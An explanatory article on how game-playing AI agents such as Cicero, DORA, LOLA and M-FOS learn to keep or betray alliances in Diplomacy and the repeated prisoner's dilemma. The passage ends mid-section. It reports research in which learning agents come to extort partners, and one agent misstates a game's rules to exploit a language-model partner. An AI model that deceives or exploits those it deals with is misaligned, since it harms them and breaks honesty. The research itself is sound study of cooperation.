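# How Cicero kept and broke alliances in Diplomacy

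## Diplomacy, and what a betrayal gains and costs

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then fight over a map of pre-First World War Europe. A team at Meta's research laboratory FAIR built Cicero, a computer program that plays the game against people and negotiates in written English. Cicero played at human level in an online league between August and October 2022, and the team described it in *Science* that December. A player needs allies to get far but must overtake them to win, so the game is a good place to study whether an agent trained only to maximise its final score can learn to leave a partner unharmed, and why it would.

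*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, the *Science* article by Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, states that Cicero reasoned about conversation purely in terms of the current turn's moves. It did not model how its messages might affect a relationship over the rest of the game, so any patience it showed with partners must have come from another part of the system. Before looking for that part, the reader needs to know what a betrayal is worth, which depends on the rules of the game.

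### How the game works

The map has 75 regions, 34 of which are supply centers. Each center counts towards a player's score and supports one unit, either an army or a fleet. Six of the seven powers start with three centers, Russia starts with four, and the other twelve start unowned. A player who reaches 18 centers, a bare majority, wins outright.

Each game year has a spring turn and a fall turn. In each turn, the players first talk, mostly in pairs and in private. Then they write an order for every unit and reveal all the orders at once, so a player cannot wait to see a promise kept before keeping their own. Nothing anyone said is binding. The official rulebook, Renegade Game Studios' *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2023), uses a lie in a routine example of how units block each other. Russia tells Germany that its army will leave Prussia but orders the army to hold, so the German units lined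 up behind it cannot move.

All units are equally strong, and one unit attacking another fails. To break through, the attacker needs a second unit to give up its own move and add its strength to the attack. This is called support, and the supporting unit may belong to a different player. *Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal* (Niculae, Kumar and colleagues, 2015), a study of 249 online games between people, gives the example of an English army in Belgium attacking a German army in the Ruhr with support from a French army in Burgundy. That makes two against one, and the German army has to retreat if nobody supports it. France has used its army's turn to help England and will presumably want something in return. Players often make no real progress on their own, which forces them to negotiate, as *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues,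 2022) points out.

Players call it a stab when someone attacks a partner who was relying on cooperation. Support makes partners useful to each other but also exposes them, since a unit that is helping abroad is not guarding anything at home. The game's schedule makes the damage worse. Centers change hands only after the fall turn, and that winter, with no talks in between, a player who gained a center may build a unit and a player who lost one usually has to remove a unit. Calhamer (1975), the game's inventor, notes in *Introduction to Diplomacy* that players usually time a surprise attack so that the first captures come in the fall. He calculates that a player with five units who captures one center from a neighbour with four soon has six against three.

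### What the score rewards

Most games end without an outright winner. Cicero's games stopped after 1908 at the latest, and the players' scores then followed a rule called sum-of-squares scoring:

$$\text{score}_i = \frac{C_i^2}{\sum_j C_j^2}$$

Here $C_i$ is the number of centers that player $i$ holds, and the sum runs over all seven players. The scores add up to 100%, so the average is a seventh, or 14.3%, and a player can only gain if others lose. Because the center counts are squared, a player with twice as many centers as another scores four times as much.

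In a hypothetical position, Russia leads with 10 supply centers. England and Germany are allies with 8 each, Italy has 5, Turkey has 3, and France and Austria are out of the game. England is deciding whether to betray Germany.

| Outcome | Russia | England | Germany | Italy | Turkey | England's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present position | 10 | 8 | 8 | 5 | 3 | 24.4% |
| England takes two centers from Germany | 10 | 10 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 37.0% |
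| England and Germany each take two from Russia | 6 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 3 | 37.0% |
| England stabs, and Germany then joins Russia | 12 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 17.8% |

In the current position, the squares add up to 262 and England's share is 64/262. A successful stab or a successful joint attack on Russia would raise that share to 100/270. The formula doesn't depend on who lost the centers, so the rule itself gives an agent that maximises this score no reason to hurt Russia rather than Germany.

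The two plans differ in timing and risk. England would gain from the stab this autumn, while the joint attack takes longer and needs Germany to keep its word throughout. If Germany strikes first and takes two centers from England, England falls to 13.3%. The stab also carries a risk, shown in the last row of the table. If Germany responds by allying with Russia, England ends up worse off than if it had done nothing.

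A rough calculation can compare stabbing Germany with staying allied. Let $p$ be the chance that Germany joins Russia after a stab, and $q$ the chance that the joint attack on Russia works, with England staying at 24.4% if it fails. Ignoring the chance that Germany stabs first, stabbing is worth about $37.0 - 19.3p$ and staying allied about $24.4 + 12.6q$. If the joint attack has an even chance of working, England should stab only if the chance of retaliation is below about a third. If the front against Russia has frozen and $q$ is zero, England should stab if the chance of retaliation is below about 65%. If the joint attack is certain to succeed, any risk of retaliation is enough reason to stay allied. England therefore does better in many cases by leaving Germany alone, even though the calculation places no value on loyalty itself.

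The gain from a stab also depends on the scoring rule. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (Gray, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes both sum-of-squares scoring and the other common system, draw-size scoring, in which everyone who survives to a draw takes an equal share. Under draw-size scoring, England has 20% both before and after the stab. The two captured centers are worth something only if they help England eliminate a player or win outright. An agent's readiness to stab may therefore depend partly on the scoring rule used in its training.

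### Retaliation, and the last turn

According to Calhamer, how likely a stabbed partner is to fight back depends on the type of player. Those he calls alliance players never break an agreement and tend to react furiously when stabbed. "Balance-of-power" players keep most agreements but break others when the position calls for it, and they tend to accept a stab as part of the game.

In human games, broken partnerships seem mostly to stay broken. Niculae and colleagues counted support between two players as an act of friendship, and an invasion or help to the other's enemy as an act of hostility. They found that friendships turned into enmity about five times as readily as the reverse. A conflict that had lasted two seasons had only a 7% chance of ending in friendship. A friendship of two seasons had a 35% chance of breaking up, against 23% for pairs who had helped each other for ten seasons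 or more. The lower rate among long partnerships may mean that trust builds over time, or that the weaker alliances had already broken and only the stronger ones were left to count.

Calhamer's advice follows the same logic. He tells players to stab only when the attack will overwhelm the victim and so prevent retaliation, and to "never stab for one unit".

Agents tuned by computer have arrived at much the same rule. *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* (Kramár, Eccles and colleagues, 2022) describes DeepMind agents that exchanged formal contracts instead of prose. In one version, two agents could agree not to attack each other's provinces or centers on the next turn. In another, they could agree on the exact moves each would make next. The researchers first let some agents break these contracts whenever a simulation of the next turn showed a benefit, assuming the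 partner kept its side. Among peers that always honoured their contracts, the agents that broke them won two to three times as often.

The researchers then changed the peers so that some refused all further dealings with an agent that had broken a contract, and others went further and punished it. A punishing agent $i$ ranked its moves by $V_i - \alpha V_j$, where $V_i$ was its own estimated chance of winning and $V_j$ was the breaker's. With $\alpha = 1$, lowering the breaker's chance counted as much as raising its own. When punishers outnumbered breakers, the breakers won less often than the punishers.

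The last experiment bears most directly on whether score-seeking can produce restraint. Kramár and colleagues built an agent that kept every contract until the immediate gain from breaking one rose above a threshold and the other players' ability to retaliate fell below a second threshold. They then searched for the pair of thresholds that won most often against six punishers. The best version kept 99.8% of its peace contracts and 99.7% of the contracts that fixed exact moves. It broke the rest late, on average at turn 82 in games that averaged 101 turns. It won only 1.7% more often than the punishers under the peace contracts and 1.0% more often under the exact-move contracts.

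So an agent tuned only to win can learn to almost never betray its partners. But this result depends on opponents that the researchers had programmed by hand to punish betrayal. Punishing also hurts the punisher, and Kramár and colleagues found that their population of punishers was only near an equilibrium, meaning that its members had some incentive to stop punishing or to start cheating themselves. The agent's learning was also limited to a search over two numbers, with the rest of the agent fixed. This leaves open the harder question of whether an agent can discover for itself both that betrayal brings punishment and that punishing is worthwhile.

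The threat of retaliation also deters a stab only if there are turns left in which to retaliate. Cicero's games end after the fall of 1908, so if England attacks on that turn, Germany has no later move in which to join Russia, and anything a joint attack would gain in 1909 doesn't count. If the stab succeeds, England scores 37.0% instead of 24.4%. Germany can make the same calculation and will expect the attack, which gives it a reason to strike first in the spring. In the theory of repeated games, the same reasoning then undermines cooperation on each earlier turn, back towards the first.

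### Trust and reputation

Keeping a promise can benefit a player in two ways, which people often confuse. It can build trust within a game, which is a partner's willingness to rely on the player because of what that player has said and done in the same game. It can also build a reputation across games, which is what others expect of the player from earlier games. A reputation helps only if others can recognise the player when they meet again.

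Trusting an ally frees units to fight elsewhere. Calhamer observes that many players hold back a unit, and later perhaps two, in case an ally turns on them. If England and Germany trust each other enough to leave their common border empty, each can send one or two more units against Russia, which is a large fraction of its force if it has eight. Players can also make agreements that require less trust. Calhamer recommends pacts in which both sides stay out of border regions that are not supply centers, because a player who breaks such a pact captures nothing on the first move, and the other has time to respond.

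Renegade Game Studios' *Quick Start Rules* tell new players that lying is part of the game, but warn that a player who lies consistently will end up without willing allies. There is also some statistical evidence that friendliness helps. In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) used a language model to label messages in human games and compared the labels with the centers each player gained in a year. The correlation with gains was 0.20 for messages that built rapport, 0.15 for reassurance, and 0.24, the highest, for plain talk about moves. All eight kinds of message they counted correlated positively with gains, so these figures hardly isolate the effect of trust. Players whose alliances are going well may simply write more friendly messages.

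Concern for reputation can make it rational to lose a game. Calhamer describes the "suicide threat", in which a player vows to give a rival all their centers unless help arrives. Carrying out the threat is pointless within that game and makes sense only if the player wants to be believed in the next one. Some players object to such threats because they link one game to another.

Players in Cicero's league games could not see each other's usernames, so they could not reward or punish it for its conduct in an earlier game unless they recognised its style. Any benefit from keeping a promise had to come within the same game, which had at most sixteen movement turns.

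### How a price on betrayal can get into a program

Whether to stab in the invented position depends on a prediction of how the game will go afterward. Four machine learning terms describe how a program might get such a prediction.

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For example, England's policy might give a 70% probability to the orders it agreed on with Germany and 30% to an attack on Denmark.

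A value function is a trained network that predicts each player's final score from the current position. SearchBot, an earlier Meta agent, used one to play no-press Diplomacy, the variant without messages. Gray and colleagues trained the network on human games to predict the final sum-of-squares scores. During play, SearchBot tried out possible orders for the current turn, simulated two or three rounds of movement, and then used the network to predict the final scores, because simulating each possibility to the end of the game would have taken far too long.

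An agent could look patient without any concept of a relationship. Suppose that in the training games, players who stabbed their way to 10 centers by 1904 mostly finished with around 20%, because the neighbour they had betrayed spent the remaining years on revenge. The network will then predict something near 20% for that position, although the formula gives 37.0% for the current board. An agent that chooses only its next move and relies on this prediction will keep its agreement. But if the network receives only the board, it has to give the same prediction whether England seized the two centers or Germany handed them over in a friendly exchange, so it can account for a grudge only as far as the position reveals one.

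Behavioural cloning trains a model to predict what human players did, so that it imitates them. A cloned policy will tend to keep or break alliances where people in the data did, so it matters a great deal which games it learns from. It can imitate these choices without estimating their consequences.

In self-play, an agent learns by playing against copies of itself. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) explains why this works in chess and can fail in Diplomacy. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, sound self-play methods converge on a strategy that, if the game is balanced, does not lose on average to any opponent. When players need to cooperate, there may be endlessly many conventions for doing so. People use only a few of them, and agents trained only against their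 own copies can settle on others. Customs about revenge could easily differ in this way. If the copies don't retaliate after a betrayal, the agent learns that betrayal carries little risk, and its training does not prepare it for people who will give up their own chances of winning to make it lose.

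## Learners in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

The repeated prisoner's dilemma is a much smaller game than Diplomacy, but it shows when an agent benefits from being patient with a partner. In each round, two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. In the version analysed in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (Axelrod and Hamilton, 1981), each player scores 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector scores 5 and the other scores 0. Defecting scores more whatever the other player does, so two players who care only about their own scores will both defect if they play only one round, and get 1 each.

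### When patience pays

Repeating the game can change this. Suppose a player values a point in the next round at γ times a point now, where γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. (Axelrod and Hamilton instead use the probability that the pair will meet again, which plays the same role in the calculation.) Suppose also that the partner plays tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying the player's previous move.

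A player who always cooperates gets 3 every round. One who always defects gets 5 once and 1 in every later round. One who alternates, starting with a defection, gets 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on. The discounted totals are:

$$\text{cooperate: } \frac{3}{1-\gamma} \qquad \text{defect: } 5+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} \qquad \text{alternate: } \frac{5}{1-\gamma^2}$$

Cooperation does at least as well as permanent defection when $3 \ge 5 - 4\gamma$, which means $\gamma \ge 1/2$. It does at least as well as alternation when $3(1+\gamma) \ge 5$, which means $\gamma \ge 2/3$. No other plan needs checking, because tit-for-tat depends only on the player's previous move. The player therefore always faces a partner who is about to either cooperate or defect, and the best move in each situation is the same every time it recurs.

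| Plan | Partner | γ = 0.4 | γ = 0.6 | γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Tit-for-tat | 5.0 | 7.5 | 30.0 |
| Always defect | Tit-for-tat | 5.7 | 6.5 | 14.0 |
| Alternate | Tit-for-tat | 6.0 | 7.8 | 26.3 |
| Always cooperate | Always defects | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always defect | Always defects | 1.7 | 2.5 | 10.0 |

When the discount factor γ is 0.6, the best plan against tit-for-tat is to cheat, make up and cheat again, because tit-for-tat forgives so quickly. That plan would be impossible with a partner who never forgave, and cooperation would be worthwhile from γ = 1/2 upward. The human Diplomacy players whom Niculae and colleagues studied seldom made up after falling out, so they were closer to the unforgiving partner in this respect.

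Against a partner who always defects, a learner loses a point each time it cooperates, and cooperating has no effect on later rounds. This is true at any discount factor γ. Giving more weight to future rewards can therefore favour cooperation only if the partner's later moves depend on the learner's own.

A whole population of defectors is stable at any γ, since a lone cooperator does worse than everyone else. But a few reciprocators who meet each other can do better than the defectors around them. By Axelrod and Hamilton's formula, at γ = 0.9 a tit-for-tat player does better than the defectors if more than one in 21 of its encounters is with another tit-for-tat player. Axelrod also invited game theorists to submit programs for a tournament with games of 200 moves. Tit-for-tat, the simplest of the 14 entries, had the highest average score, and it won again in a second round with 62 entries.

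### A known last round

These calculations assume that another round is always possible. If both players know which round is the last, cooperation breaks down from the end backward, as it does from the final turn of a Diplomacy game. Both defect in the last round, so cooperating in the round before can't earn cooperation in return. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to every earlier round, however long the game is.

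In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) cite many experiments in which both players commonly cooperated for at least some time and earned more than backward induction predicts. They propose that this can happen if one player, Column, thinks there is a small probability δ that the other, Row, can only play tit-for-tat, even if Row is in fact entirely self-interested.

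If Row defects when tit-for-tat would cooperate, Column learns that Row is not committed to tit-for-tat. By backward induction, both then defect until the end. An early defection therefore gives Row one good round but loses all the cooperation that could have followed. While many rounds remain, a self-interested Row does better by imitating tit-for-tat. Column may strongly suspect the imitation, but Row still behaves like a reciprocator, so Column also does better by cooperating. Near the end, Row has less future cooperation to lose and stops imitating tit-for-tat.

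Kreps and colleagues derived a limit on how early Row can stop reciprocating. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, Row is certain to imitate tit-for-tat as long as more than $2 + 6/\delta$ rounds remain. If δ is 5%, that is 122 rounds, so in a 1,000-round game Row is sure to reciprocate for the first 878. The number of rounds in which either player defects also has an upper limit, which depends on δ but not on the length of the game.

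Cicero's games were much shorter, with sixteen movement turns. For a prisoner's dilemma of sixteen rounds, the formula guarantees nothing unless δ is above 43%. The true threshold is probably much lower, because the bound is loose. Kreps and colleagues give an example in which Row is certain to be committed and their bound still allows defection in the last ten rounds, although defection should occur only in the last round.

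Even if Column knows that Row is self-interested, Row still has a reason to pretend otherwise as long as Row isn't sure that Column knows, and Column has a reason to pretend to believe it. Economists call this a reputation effect, but it is a case of trust within a game, because the belief forms and brings its benefits during a single game.

Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the model on people and found that it predicted their behaviour well. Doubt about when the game ends can also make cooperation possible. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds is enough.

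### Agents that learn independently

The theory shows that cooperation can be an equilibrium, meaning that neither player gains by changing strategy alone. Permanent defection by both players is an equilibrium too, and an agent that learns by trial and error could end up in either.

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, tested this with very simple agents. Each agent's policy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The payoffs were -1 each for mutual cooperation and -2 each for mutual defection. When only one agent defected, it got 0 and the other got -3. These payoffs make both thresholds 1/2. The researchers set γ to 0.96, well above that, so cooperating with a reciprocator would earn more than defecting.

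The agents started with random policies, and each repeatedly adjusted its own policy in the direction that would raise its score if the other agent stayed as it was. Over 50 runs, these "naive learners" ended with an average of -1.98 per round, which is almost complete mutual defection. A partner with a random policy is, on average, no more likely to cooperate after cooperation than after defection, so defecting earns a higher score. Both agents therefore move towards defection, and soon defecting is each agent's best response to the other.

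Foerster and colleagues then gave each agent a rule called LOLA, which takes into account that the other agent is learning too. Let $\theta^1$ and $\theta^2$ be the two agents' policy settings, and $V^1$ and $V^2$ their expected scores. A LOLA agent changes its settings by

$$\Delta\theta^1 = \alpha\,\nabla_{\theta^1}V^1 + \alpha\eta\,\left(\nabla_{\theta^2}V^1\right)^{T}\nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2$$

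where $\alpha$ and $\eta$ are step sizes. The first term is the naive learner's whole rule. The second combines two effects: how agent 1's score depends on agent 2's policy, and how agent 1's policy changes the direction in which agent 2 will learn. If reciprocating now would make agent 2 learn to cooperate, this term pushes agent 1 towards reciprocating.

Two LOLA agents averaged -1.06 per round, and Foerster and colleagues put the probability that they were playing tit-for-tat at 81.0%, compared with 20.8% for naive learners. In a separate comparison, a LOLA agent scored -1.28 against a naive learner, which scored -1.54. Both did better than two naive learners would have done against each other.

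These figures come from agents that could read each other's settings and calculate the effects exactly. When they had to estimate the effects from sampled games, the average fell to -1.17. In a harder game, two players collect coloured coins, and each hurts the other by taking coins of the other's colour. LOLA agents took their own colour about 80% of the time, or about 60% when they had to infer the other's policy from its behaviour. Naive learners took coins regardless of colour.

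LOLA also assumes that the other agent is a naive learner, which is false when two LOLA agents meet. *COLA* (Willi, Treutlein et al., 2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant" because each agent expects to shape the other without having to adapt in turn. This did little harm in the prisoner's dilemma but serious harm in the game of chicken, where two drivers lose 100 points each if neither swerves. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi et al., 2022) found that two LOLA agents averaged -85.96 in that game.

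### From reciprocity to extortion

LOLA looks one learning step ahead, while M-FOS, an agent built by Lu and colleagues, looks much further. M-FOS treats each whole repeated game as a single move in a larger game. After each repeated game, the other agent updates its policy by its own learning rule, and M-FOS chooses the policy it will use next. It trains to maximise its total score over 100 such updates, and it does not need to know the other agent's learning rule. The scores below are averages per round, with the same payoffs Foerster and colleagues used.

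| First agent | Second agent | First agent's score | Second agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | Naive learner | -1.98 | -1.98 |
| LOLA | Naive learner | -1.30 | -1.52 |
| LOLA | LOLA | -1.09 | -1.09 |
| M-FOS | Naive learner | -0.51 | -2.14 |
| M-FOS | LOLA | -0.73 | -2.09 |
| M-FOS | M-FOS | -1.01 | -1.01 |

Against a naive learner, M-FOS did far better than it would have under mutual cooperation, and the naive learner did worse than if both had always defected. M-FOS played tit-for-tat until the other agent had learned to cooperate. It then alternated between outright defection and a policy close to extortion, exploiting how gradually a naive learner changes its policy.

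Press and Dyson proved in 2012 that some fixed strategies force a linear relationship between the two players' scores. Under an extortionate strategy of this kind, the partner still does best by cooperating, but most of the gain goes to the extorter. M-FOS learned a close approximation of such a strategy when Lu and colleagues paired it with an agent that always played the best response to M-FOS's next policy, and it averaged a score of -0.71.

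The result against LOLA is less solid. Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS with two optimisation methods and reported the better score for each pairing. With the method that did worse against LOLA, M-FOS scored -1.03 and LOLA scored -1.02, which is ordinary cooperation.

Two M-FOS agents learned to play something close to tit-for-tat with each other. Their training began with naive learners as partners and gradually replaced them with other M-FOS agents. An agent that takes a partner's reactions into account may therefore cooperate with the partner or exploit it, depending on whether the partner can resist.

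### Responding to a partner and shaping how it learns

Responding to a partner's reactions within a game is a different ability from shaping how the partner learns. If England leaves Germany alone because Germany would retaliate next year, England is predicting moves that are already part of Germany's present strategy. An agent shapes its partner's learning when it acts now so that the partner adopts a different strategy later. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (Khan, Willi and colleagues, 2023) defines shaping as acting to manipulate the other player's learning and the behaviour that follows from it.

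*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) describes a naive agent as one that bases its decisions only on the current game. A learning-aware agent sees a long series of games, during which the other agents update their policies, and its training credits an early action with its effect on those updates.

Two LOLA agents shape each other during training, and the tit-for-tat policy they learn still rewards cooperation and punishes defection when its settings are frozen. A program like Cicero, which played people under hidden usernames, could hardly shape a particular person over a series of games. Responding within the game was enough to make patience worthwhile, provided the program could predict how people would react.

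### Training with varied partners

LOLA and M-FOS are both designed to account for the other player's learning. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* that this may be unnecessary if the training partners are varied enough. They trained small neural networks with memory on prisoner's dilemma games of 100 rounds. Each learner played half its games against another learner and half against a simple fixed player with five randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating. The learner was not told which kind of partner it had and had to work this out from the moves.

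On average over ten runs, the learners converged on cooperating with each other under both training methods that Weis and colleagues tried. When the researchers removed the fixed players, the learners fell into mutual defection. The same happened when they kept the fixed players but told each learner at the start who its partner was. The variety of partners therefore mattered because it forced the learners to read their partner's behaviour and adjust to it during the game.

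The researchers then took the process apart:

1. They trained an agent against only the fixed players. It learned to identify each one within a game and move towards the best response.
2. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned extortion, since a partner that adapts to whatever it meets will also adapt to unfair treatment.
3. They trained two of these extorters against each other. Each pushed the other to cooperate more, first within games and then in what they learned from one game to the next.

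A frozen network that adjusts during a game is still learning in a sense, and its partner can influence that learning within a single game, which blurs the line between responding and shaping. The third step was also fragile. With one of the two training methods, some pairs learned to cooperate but later collapsed into defection.

The games had a fixed length, so by backward induction the learners should have defected in every round. Weis and colleagues chose 100 rounds because that was long enough for their small networks to behave as if the game had no end. So in practice, a fixed last round undermines cooperation only among agents that have learned to exploit it.

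Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) found in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* that ordinary reinforcement learning removes the habits of cooperation that language models have absorbed from humans. They disguised the prisoner's dilemma with the neutral labels A and B and trained several open models by self-play, rewarding each agent only for its own score. Every model's scores started above the level of mutual defection and gradually fell to it.

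They then used Advantage Alignment, a cheaper relative of LOLA. An "advantage" measures how much better things went for an agent than expected. Ordinary training reinforces agent 1's action in round $t$ in proportion to its own advantage, $A^1_t$. Advantage Alignment replaces this with

$$A^1_t + \beta\gamma\,A^2_t\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{\,t-k}A^1_k$$

where $\beta$ sets the weight of the added term. The sum covers how agent 1 has fared in earlier rounds, with recent rounds counting most. If it has fared well, training reinforces actions that help agent 2. If it has fared badly, training reinforces actions that hurt agent 2. The rule has reciprocity built into it, and agents need access to each other's advantages during training, though not afterwards. Agents trained this way averaged 2.96 points a round in the prisoner's dilemma, close to full cooperation, compared with 1.0 without the added term.

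Piche and colleagues also built a bargaining game with messages, in which two players divide coins that are worth ten times as much to one of them. Agents trained to maximise the pair's combined score did almost perfectly together, with 49.9 points each, but earned 17.5 against greedy agents, which took 50.6. Advantage Alignment agents averaged 41.6 with each other. Against greedy agents, they earned 26.2 and limited them to 30.0. They also took some advantage of the unconditional cooperators, earning 44.9 to the cooperators' 37.1.

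In another test, the researchers trained a new agent to maximize only its own score against a frozen partner. Against OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, set to reason only briefly, it learned to exploit its partner, sometimes by misstating the rules that decided who valued the coins more. It learned to cooperate when its partner was an Advantage Alignment agent. The method is still unreliable, as two of its eight training runs ended in greedy play.

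Piche and colleagues had their agents play some training games against stored earlier versions of themselves, to add variety. When they kept these older partners but removed the Advantage Alignment term, every run still ended in greedy play. This result probably differs from those of Weis and colleagues because the partners varied in a different way. When an agent is drifting towards defection, its earlier versions behave much like the current one, while players drawn at random include some that reward cooperation and punish defection. Self-play can't supply such partners unless the agent has already begun to reciprocate.

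## DORA: self-play without human data

DORA is a program that learned no-press Diplomacy without seeing any human games. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained one version for a two-player variant and another for the full seven-player game. They worked at the Meta laboratory that built Cicero, and its next agent after DORA reused most of DORA's training procedure. Because DORA trained only with copies of itself, it could learn to spare a partner only if sparing one of those copies improved its own results.

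### How DORA learned

DORA has two neural networks, a value function and a network that proposes orders, and both start with random weights. A player often has more than $10^{20}$ legal ways to order its units in a turn, far too many to try, so the proposal network narrows them down to a few dozen. Both networks receive the current board, the previous board and the most recent orders.

On each turn of a training game, the program goes through these steps:

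1. The proposal network suggests up to 50 sets of orders for each player.
2. The program works out the positions that combinations of these orders would produce, and the value function predicts the scores from there.
3. A procedure called regret matching looks for an equilibrium of this one-turn game. It simulates the turn 256 times, and each player shifts towards the orders that would have earned more in the earlier simulations than the ones it chose.
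4. The program searches for better orders that the proposal network missed, and adds any it finds.
5. Each copy plays its part of the equilibrium, though about one time in ten it picks a candidate at random, which leads the games into unfamiliar positions.

The program then trains the proposal network to suggest the orders that the equilibrium used, and it corrects the value function:

$$V(s) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,V(s) + \alpha\Big(r(s) + \gamma \sum_{a'} \sigma(a')\,V\big(f(s,a')\big)\Big)$$

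Here $s$ is the current position, and $V(s)$ gives each player's predicted score. Each $a'$ is a combination of orders for all players, $\sigma(a')$ is its probability in the equilibrium, and $f(s,a')$ is the position it leads to. The sum is therefore the average prediction one turn later. The reward $r(s)$ comes from the result of the game, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and the learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far each correction moves the old estimate.

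Suppose the value function predicts 33% for England just after it stabs Germany, but equilibrium play on the next turn leads to positions worth 25% on average. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 1$, the estimate drops to 32.2%, and repeated corrections bring it close to 25%. The position before the stab then becomes less promising for an attacker too. In this way, retaliation years later can lower the estimated value of a stab even though the training search looks only one turn ahead, but only if the copies retaliate.

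Step 4 uses a method called double oracle, the "DO" in DORA. Without it, the program would never test a good move that the proposal network didn't suggest. In one two-player game against a person, the program's French army stood next to Austria's centers and looked safe. Austria had more than four million legal sets of orders, and exactly two of them would dislodge the army. The program had considered neither, but human players quickly found them.

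Random sampling would almost never find such a move. DORA instead starts from orders that already look good, picks a spot on the map, and gives new orders to the player's units around it. It tests about a thousand of these variants against the other players' equilibrium orders and adds the best one if it gains enough. In the two-player game, this raised the agent's Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, from 927 to 1023, which corresponds to scoring about 63% against the weaker version.

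### Results against people and against bots

The two-player variant pits France against Austria. Five of the best human players of this variant, including the top-ranked player on the site webDiplomacy, played 26 games against DORA. DORA won all 13 of its games as Austria and scored 73% as France, which players consider the harder side. Its overall score was 87%, or 78% after correcting for luck in its randomised choice of orders.

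In 2021, Bakhtin and colleagues ran all their seven-player tests against bots. They placed one agent among six copies of another, so an agent as good as the rest would score 14.3%. Two of the opponents, DipNet and SearchBot, stood in for human players. DipNet imitates moves from human games, and SearchBot adds a one-turn search to a similar imitation policy.

Bakhtin and colleagues tested a retrained DORA against people in 2022. It played 50 games, each with six people who knew that one player was a bot but not which one.

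| Game | DORA's opponents | People or bots | DORA's score | Score for equal play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-player, 2021 | Five top players, one at a time | People | 87% (78% corrected) | 50% |
| Seven-player, 2021 | Six copies of DipNet | Bots | 22.8% | 14.3% |
| Seven-player, 2021 | Six copies of SearchBot | Bots | 11.0% | 14.3% |
| Seven-player, 2021 | Six copies of a separately trained DORA | Bots | 7.5% and 3.2% | 14.3% |
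| Seven-player, 2022 | Six people | People | 13% | 14.3% |

The last score has a standard error of three percentage points, so DORA may have been an average player in that group. By Elo rating it came 32nd of the 43 participants with at least five games. That is much worse than its results in the two-player variant, where it beat the best players, but not as bad as some later summaries suggest. In the *Science* article on Cicero, for example, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues write that the self-play algorithm "performed poorly in games with multiple human players".

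DORA's 22.8% against DipNet is also less impressive than it looks, because an imitation policy with a newer network, and no search or self-play, scored 23.4% in the same test. But the imitators did far worse when one of them played against six DORAs. SearchBot scored 1.1% and DipNet scored 0.0%.

### Why the guarantee needs two players

Self-play is guaranteed to find a safe strategy in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss. At equilibrium, the opponent cannot gain by switching strategies, so no switch can hurt the agent. Anthony, Eccles and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration*, add that solutions to such games are interchangeable, so it doesn't matter if the two sides have learned different ones.

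Bakhtin and colleagues proved that an idealised form of DORA's procedure, which considers every legal order and visits every position infinitely often, reaches an equilibrium in these games. The real program only approximates this procedure. The two-player DORA was superhuman, but an opponent trained specifically to beat it won about 90% of their games.

In the full game, scores still add up to 100%, but the guarantee no longer holds once there is a third player. MacQueen and Wright (2023), in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*, give an example with two rivals and a bystander. Each rival attacks either the other rival or the bystander, who can relax or defend. A relaxed bystander loses a point to each attacker. If only one rival attacks the bystander, the other rival takes a point from that attacker.

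When the rivals attack each other, no one can gain by changing plans alone. A rival who turned on the bystander would win a point from the bystander but lose one to the other rival. Relaxing is therefore an equilibrium strategy for the bystander. But if both rivals turn on the bystander together, each gains a point and the bystander loses two. A bystander trained only with rivals that fought each other would have no reason to learn to defend.

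Self-play can still work well without a guarantee, and programs trained by self-play have beaten professionals at multiplayer poker. MacQueen and Wright prove that self-play remains reliable in games that nearly break down into separate contests between pairs of players, if an equilibrium of the whole game is close to an equilibrium of each contest. Their experiments suggest that self-play in poker leads to strategies for which this roughly holds. Diplomacy looks like a much worse fit, because the value of a support order depends on a second player's move against a third.

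### Two conventions for the same alliance

Cooperation also requires partners to choose matching actions. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents* (2026) uses the philosopher David Lewis's definition of a convention as a self-sustaining regularity that solves a coordination problem with more than one possible solution. Diplomacy has many such problems. For example, two allies attacking a third player must settle which unit advances and which supports, and the support counts only if it matches the move exactly.

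Suppose there are two ways to signal an alliance in no-press Diplomacy. A player can support a neighbour's army where it stands, or move its own army away from the border. Each player gets 2 points if both use the same signal and 0 otherwise. Suppose also that people use the first signal 90% of the time.

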